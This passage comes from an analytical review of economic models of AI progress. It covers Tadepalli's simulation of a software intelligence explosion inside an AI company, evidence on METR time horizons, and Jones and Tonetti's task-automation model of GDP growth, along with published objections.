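| 1.31 | 1.35 | 3.45 | 7.9 |
| 1.87 | 1.92 | 4.9 | 11 |

*Capability returns for different values of k and σ.*

If horizons doubled only every 196 days, their average pace since 2019, capability returns at σ = 0 would be 0.90 even with k at 1.31. The capability condition therefore might not hold if tasks cannot replace each other at all.

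### What the simulation adds

To see how much these uncertainties matter together, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above one | 49% |
| Only capability returns above one | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above one | 7% |
| Both returns below one | 7% |

*Results of Tadepalli's simulation.*

The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Efficiency returns were smaller in 80% of draws. This result is more robust than the 49% figure because it does not depend on whether either return is above or below one.

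The 49% is the share of simulation draws that produce an explosion, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of one. He chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, and widening or shifting a range would change the share without any new fact about AI. He also drew every input independently, although efficiency and the software share of horizon growth both depend on the speed of algorithmic progress. If algorithms are improving faster than he thinks, both returns should be higher, so high values of the two should occur together more often than in his simulation.

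Efficiency growth matters most. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The range used for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year, excludes Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency grows 10-fold a year, or 2.3 log points.

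He concludes from this that a government that wanted to prevent an explosion could limit efficiency growth, since slower capability growth would make no difference until it became the tighter constraint. At his central estimate, lowering efficiency returns by 6% would be enough. But the required cut is that small only because the central estimate is so close to one. If the true return were 2.5, regulators would have to cut it by 60%. Inference efficiency also makes AI cheaper for everyone else, so limiting it could keep prices higher.

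### Why σ between tasks matters so little

Learning the true σ would remove only 2% of the variance, because σ affects capability returns but not efficiency returns, and capability returns are usually well above the threshold. With the other inputs at their central values, increasing σ from 0 to 0.83 raises capability returns from 1.35 to 7.9, but the smaller return is the efficiency return, which stays at 1.07.

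σ does make a difference in draws where k is small or horizons grow slowly. If every draw used σ = 0, both conditions would hold in about a third of them. At σ = 0.83, they would hold in 56%, which is as high as σ can take the share because efficiency fails in the rest. That is a noticeable difference, but far smaller than the one between slow and fast efficiency growth.

The result depends on the human-only share shrinking forever. Suppose AI never learns the last 5% of research tasks, perhaps because nobody can specify what good judgement is. Research effort then has a fixed ceiling, and efficiency gains cannot sustain the acceleration. The ceiling is 20 times the effort of the human researchers at σ = 0, 400 times at σ = 1/2 and about 2,200 times at σ = 0.61. In that case, σ largely determines how much progress the company makes before the human-only tasks limit it.

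### How far time horizons can be trusted

METR's figures are much more reliable for how fast time horizons grow than for how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Tadepalli needs only the growth rate, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect his analysis.

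Growth is harder to establish for the newest models, because few of the test tasks are difficult enough for them. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In a March note, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

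The long tasks also determine the estimate of k. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks estimated to take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 for Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that Tadepalli uses. He points out that only five of the 31 have measured completion times, and that the longest measured task in the suite took 18.5 hours. But the explosion condition concerns what happens as horizons grow to weeks, months and beyond. With his central value of k, tasks longer than a 40-hour week would account for only about 4% of research hours. That seems low for a field where one project can occupy a team for months, though a long project may consist of many shorter tasks.

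Even within the measured range, a tenfold longer horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the growth that Tadepalli uses may have required less progress than the longer horizons suggest. But growth did not slow afterwards. By Lee's figures, horizons rose from 4 to 40 minutes in the 21 months to December 2024, and then to 12 hours in the next 14 months.

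Real research is a harder test than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents working alone on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve fitted to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every five months, slightly longer than the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli uses.

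Task length alone is a poor guide to what AI can do. Tadepalli's curve implies that a model with a 16-hour horizon could already do 88% of research work, if METR's tasks were a fair sample of it. He does not make that claim or need it for his argument, but it is hard to reconcile with agents that fail most tasks of four to eight hours. Success at OpenAI also depended heavily on the kind of work, ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

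Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, emphasizes the stricter measure of 80% success and finds that OpenAI's horizon on real research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Tadepalli treats the success rate as irrelevant because Kwa and colleagues found the same doubling time at 50% and 80%. If the doubling times differ in real research, the speed of automation depends on how reliable AI must be before people stop doing the task themselves. Even then, at Tadepalli's central values, capability would become the bottleneck only if the horizon took at least 14 months to double, about three times as long as he assumes.

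METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet the newest models were rated "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This suggests that AI is improving at work that requires judgement, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Without such a trend, nobody can tell whether the last human-only tasks will keep shrinking at the rate the model requires.

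### Compute and research taste outside the model

The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Including experiment compute could weaken the efficiency condition considerably. If experiment compute accounts for two thirds of research inputs, total inputs have grown by about 1.15 log points a year, and efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80. Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute would lower them further, to about 0.27, even at σ = 1. The small role of σ between tasks therefore isn't evidence about σ between labour and experiments, which Tadepalli does not model.

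He also does not ask whether a company with a fixed stock of chips could train each new generation of AI while running a large population of AI researchers, although he does remove training compute's past contribution to horizon growth. Moving chips from research to training would reduce the company's AI labour, while moving them the other way might delay the next improvement in capability.

He also treats quality and compute as interchangeable within a task. An AI that writes better code with the same compute counts as more efficient, just like one that writes the same code with less compute. This implies that enough mediocre attempts can replace one excellent attempt, which is the assumption he rejected for research as a whole. The assumption is more reasonable for fixing a bug, where a company can run many attempts and keep the one that works, than for choosing a research direction, where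 a thousand mediocre proposals may not contain a good one and someone would still have to recognize it.

For the same reason, the model cannot represent an explosion driven by AI with better research taste than any person. Such an AI would raise efficiency at choosing research directions, but the benchmarks behind the 0.92 would not show this gain because they measure the cost of reaching a fixed score.

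## Slow human tasks in the wider economy

In Tadepalli's model, tasks that only people can do hold back research inside one AI company. Jones and Tonetti study the same kind of bottleneck in the whole American economy, where output is gross domestic product (GDP) and the slow input is human labour on tasks not yet automated. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, they find that income in 2060 would be only 13% above its present trend if automation continued as in the past. Even with much faster automation, growth in their model takes decades to become explosive.

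Slow human tasks can limit what an economy produces even while AI keeps improving. An AI system could become infinitely good at writing software and GDP would barely rise, because people would still have to build houses and look after patients. Slow GDP growth would therefore not be evidence that AI progress had stalled. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harms forward, since breaking a single link can do great damage. For example, a criminal could use an AI's superhuman software skills to attack the financial system long before those skills made most people much richer.

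### Splitting past growth between people and machines

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of capital and labour combined. In American private business it grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti split this growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' advantage.

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus other influences such as how well the economy allocates its resources. The machines' advantage is how many percentage points faster productivity grows on machines' tasks than on people's.

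Neither part appears in official statistics, so Jones and Tonetti infer both. Output per worker and labour's share of income imply that labour became 2.3% more effective each year. Some of that gain came from automation, which concentrates people on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this adds at least x/(1 − σ). With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, it adds 2.4 percentage points, which leaves a baseline of at most −0.1%. Machines must then account for all of TFP growth. Since capital received 35% of income on average, the machines' advantage was at least 3.6 points a year.

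The baseline excludes the effect of more schooling, which official statistics count as an increase in labour, so a value near zero is more plausible than it sounds. Jones and Tonetti think today's graduates are probably not much better than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

The words "at most" and "at least" depend on the assumption that firms automate tasks with higher than average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti justify this assumption by Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines. They leave testing the assumption to later work. If firms had mostly automated tasks that needed little labour, people's own improvement could have contributed more.

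### Measuring automation with ChatGPT

No statistical office records how many tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the share. For each industry, they asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed at the start of the period. They then asked what fraction of each task machines performed in various years, and averaged the answers with equal weights. The estimated automated share for private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

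Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and in their January draft they described it as the key weak link in their results. If machines had taken over tasks half as fast, the automated share would have reached 64% by 2023 instead of 81%. An error of that size seems quite possible when a language model estimates how whole industries worked over seven decades. It would cut the machines' minimum advantage from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, so people's improvement and other influences could explain almost all of TFP growth. The lists also leave out new kinds of work, such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti treat these as new ways of doing old tasks, but counting them as new human tasks would probably lower the measured rate of automation.

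The paper uses ChatGPT's estimates to calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. With σ at 0.3, spending on those tasks would have dwindled, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42%. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. This minimum is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 1/2, where productivity would have fallen. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum loss the method guarantees is about 3% or less.

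The losses are smaller in most single industries. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least 57% of TFP growth in car making, 50% in retail and software, and 20% in computers. Jones and Tonetti attribute the smaller losses mainly to the later starting date, which gives them less time to build up.

The 87% also depends on what counts as a contribution from automation. It measures what the economy would have lost if machines had improved just as fast without taking on new tasks. This is accounting rather than prediction, because inventors would have had different incentives in such a world. If only the switch from worker to machine counts, automation contributed zero, because the two cost the same at that moment. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarizes a February talk in which Jones and Tonetti put the contribution at about half.

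### The evidence for a σ of 0.3

Jones and Tonetti's σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is about half the value in GATE or Davidson's model. They take it from a review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, which found a mean elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti also cite studies that found 0.4 to 0.7. Automation in response to wages raises the elasticity between capital and labour above σ, so they treat all these estimates as upper limits on σ.

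They also point to computers' share of income in American business, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If σ is below one, this share should fall as computing power grows, but it has fallen slowly. The number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50-million-fold since the 1970s, or roughly 0.35 log points a year. If computers had done the same tasks throughout, growth at that rate and the decline since 2000 would together imply σ of about 0.96. At σ = 0.3, the share would have dropped by more than half every year. Computers have clearly taken on new tasks since 2000, which would have raised their share, so σ could still be 0.3. But the falling share alone doesn't show that σ is anywhere near that low.

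### What unlimited software and unlimited office work would add

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti use the unlimited-input formula to estimate how much AI could add to today's economy. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. An infinite supply of it would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 1/2, and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3.

They then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all paid human work, a rough stand-in for everything a remote worker could do on a computer. This work accounts for a third of GDP. Under the formula, output rises by 19% at σ = 0.3 (the paper prints 18%), by 50% at σ = 1/2, and to 3.4 times its original level at σ = 3/4.

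These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes that people whose work is automated do not take other jobs and that the stock of buildings and machines stays the same. The table shows the gains when both assumptions are relaxed.

| σ | Nothing else adjusts | Displaced people move to the remaining human tasks | They move, and capital grows as much as output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.7-fold |
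| 1/2 | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 3/4 | 3.4-fold | 4.7-fold | 16-fold |

*Gain in GDP when AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a third of GDP.*

The second and third columns of gains are optimistic because they assume that a former accountant is as good a nurse or electrician as the people already doing those jobs. Retraining and investment also take years. But the two columns show that a low σ does not by itself limit the gain to a fifth of GDP.

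Unlimited code also wouldn't be enough to produce unlimited software, because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and fix what breaks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If coding accounts for half of the cost of a release, a σ of 0.3 between coding and everything else would turn 2.8 times as much coding into 1.3 times as many releases. A σ of one would give the same result if coding accounts for only a quarter of the cost. The finding is therefore consistent with weak links but doesn't establish how easily coding can substitute for the other work. Counting releases also doesn't distinguish a major product from a small update.

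### Two simulated futures

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation leads to more automation. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Firms then give machines more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. The research equation has λ = 1 and φ = −2, so new ideas get much harder to find. People get better at their tasks by only 0.5% a year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. σ stays at 0.3.

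They simulate two speeds of AI progress. On the slower path, machines' productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, as it has in private business since 1950. On the faster path, the gap in every industry is 9.5 points, as it was in computer manufacturing. For each speed, they consider three endings, in which machines eventually do every task, never do the last 3%, or approach full automation without reaching it.

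On the slower path, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The three endings are indistinguishable for about 75 years. On the faster path, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks, in which case growth eventually falls to its ceiling of 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

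The faster path starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual long-run rate, so it is not a forecast from today's economy.

Jones and Tonetti's model matches the historical data only if influences on productivity other than automation reduced growth by 0.6 percentage points a year. They assume this drag slowly fades to zero, which accounts for part of the acceleration on the slower path. If it faded completely, that alone would add more to growth than the whole increase from 2% to 2.5%.

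The numbers are also still changing. In the January draft, the gain by 2060 was 19% instead of 13%. In a May talk with the same title as his essay, Jones (2026) showed a gain of 15%, with growth on the faster path reaching 13% a year by 2040. The slow start appears in every version, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

### Why even the explosive case is slow

Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback in a number they call Φ, which is different from the exponent φ. When total output rises by 1%, research spending does too, and the resulting ideas and automation eventually raise income per person by Φ%. In their model,

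Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × [p + q × s/(1 − s)].

Here a 1% increase in ideas makes people p% better at their tasks and machines q% better at theirs, and s is capital's long-run share of income. The fraction s/(1 − s) includes the effect of reinvesting higher output in more capital. With λ/(1 − φ) at 1/3, p at 0.5 and s at about 0.36, Φ is 0.95 on the slower path, where q is 4.13, and 2.06 on the faster path, where q is 9.96.

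If Φ is above one, each round of growth causes a larger one, and growth explodes. If Φ is below one, growth in income per person settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth, which is 19% a year when Φ is 0.95 and the population grows 1% a year. If machines keep taking over the remaining tasks, growth approaches that rate, but so gradually that it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.

A value as close to one as 0.95 could easily fall on either side. If capital's share stayed at its 2023 level of 42% instead of settling at 36%, Φ would be 1.16. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that relates Φ to observable quantities:

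Φ ≈ (people's improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output.

The table applies it with people improving 0.5% a year and total output growing 3%.

| σ | 0.85% of remaining tasks automated a year | 1.7% a year | 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

*Approximate value of Φ. ChatGPT's estimates imply 1.7% a year for private business and about 4% for computers.*

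Both σ and the ChatGPT estimates therefore help determine whether growth eventually explodes. They matter less for the next few decades, because growth just above the threshold accelerates extremely slowly. In a simplified version of the model, income becomes infinite after

1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

years. With Φ at 1.16 and growth starting at 2%, that takes about 300 years.

On the faster path, with Φ at 2.06 and growth starting at 4.2%, the same formula gives about 22 years, but the full simulation takes almost 40. The simplified version has no separate tasks. In the full model, better machines raise output only a little while people still perform essential tasks, so the explosion arrives only once those tasks have almost disappeared.

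### Objections to the model of ideas

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) finds the historical accounting reasonable but doubts it will persuade people who expect rapid growth. His main complaint is that nothing in the model is specific to AI.

One example is that a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks at once. Coey argues that in practice companies would have strong incentives to direct research at the tasks that hold everything else back. But they have always had such incentives, so the historical rate of automation already reflects some targeting. Growth would be faster than in the simulations only if AI made it much easier than before to redirect research towards a bottleneck.

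The model also can't represent AI that improves itself, because in the model better AI leads to more research only by raising GDP. A software intelligence explosion could start and finish inside a company before GDP had noticeably changed. Adding self-improvement to the model would not necessarily produce an economic explosion, however. Very rapid progress in AI might only make machines almost infinitely productive at office work, and the earlier table shows that the gain from this can be modest when σ is low.

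Coey also questions whether φ and λ will stay the same. AI might help scientists combine earlier discoveries, which would raise φ, and direct their effort better, which would raise λ. Raising φ from −2 to −1 would increase Φ on the slower path from 0.95 to about 1.4. By the simplified formula, income would still take more than a century to become infinite, compared with less than 30 years if φ were zero. Improvements in research would therefore have to be very large to change what people living now can expect, though modest ones would still change the distant future.

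Coey would also extend the model to let people and machines work on a task together. In the current model, better computers don't make people any better at the tasks that aren't automated. If AI helped nurses and electricians do their own work 2% better each year, the growth ceiling under incomplete automation would be at least 2% instead of 0.5%. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than modeling them.

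### Objections to the pace of automation

Growth could still become much faster even if σ is 0.3. Past machines mostly did one job each, so every remaining task needed its own invention. AI systems can transfer what they learn from one task to another. If robots gained the same ability around 2030, they could take over many of the slow tasks within a few years. Human labour would then no longer limit growth, even with a low σ between tasks, although energy or raw materials might. Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 for private business and in 2017 for most industries, too early to show such a change.

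Machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year, ten times the historical rate, for automation's contribution, x/(1 − σ), to bring total growth to 30% a year at σ = 0.3. Tadepalli estimates an even faster pace for AI research, but that work is done on a computer.

Most of Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades are of another kind, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In his talk, Jones noted that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 contest held by DARPA, the American military's research agency. This shows that wide use can come long after a demonstration, but it is weaker evidence about general-purpose robots, because much of those 20 years went into solving problems specific to driving.

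*Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The paper contrasts this with Jones and Tonetti, but their faster path leads to the same conclusion. The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly machines can take over the remaining tasks, and less about whether bottlenecks prevent explosive growth.

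### How large a temporary surge could be

Growth could also be explosive for a while and then stop at a bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. One of their three arguments for expecting it is that automating many tasks quickly would raise output sharply, even if the surge didn't last.

Jones and Tonetti's equations show how large such a surge could be. If automation raised the machines' share of tasks from 81% to 97% and then stopped forever, people would end up doing the remaining 3%. Machines would by then be so productive that only labour would limit output.

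| σ | Total rise in income per person | Yearly growth if it takes 10 years | Yearly growth if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8-fold | 23% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 18-fold | 33% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 69-fold | 53% | 15% |

*Gain from automating all but 3% of tasks, leaving out people's own improvement.*

At σ = 0.3, the economy could grow explosively for a decade before slowing to at most 0.5% a year. Knowing that a bottleneck is permanent therefore doesn't help much in predicting growth before the economy reaches it.

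Slow growth in capital might stop the surge earlier. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, the economy invests a fifth of its output and owns capital worth two and a half years of output. Investment therefore adds 8% to the capital stock each year, or 3% after wear and tear. Growth of 33% a year would require people to save far more, or machines to improve so fast that a modest number could do the work.

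Erdil and Besiroglu think AI workers could become the kind of capital that grows quickly. They estimate that the computing hardware for one AI worker might cost about $15,000, based on a rough estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. If such workers could replace people in every job, investing about 20% of output would be enough for growth above 30% a year, even without technological progress. Their calculation assumes that no tasks are left to people and that σ between capital and labour is one, so it does not apply to an economy where people still do 3% of tasks. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century.
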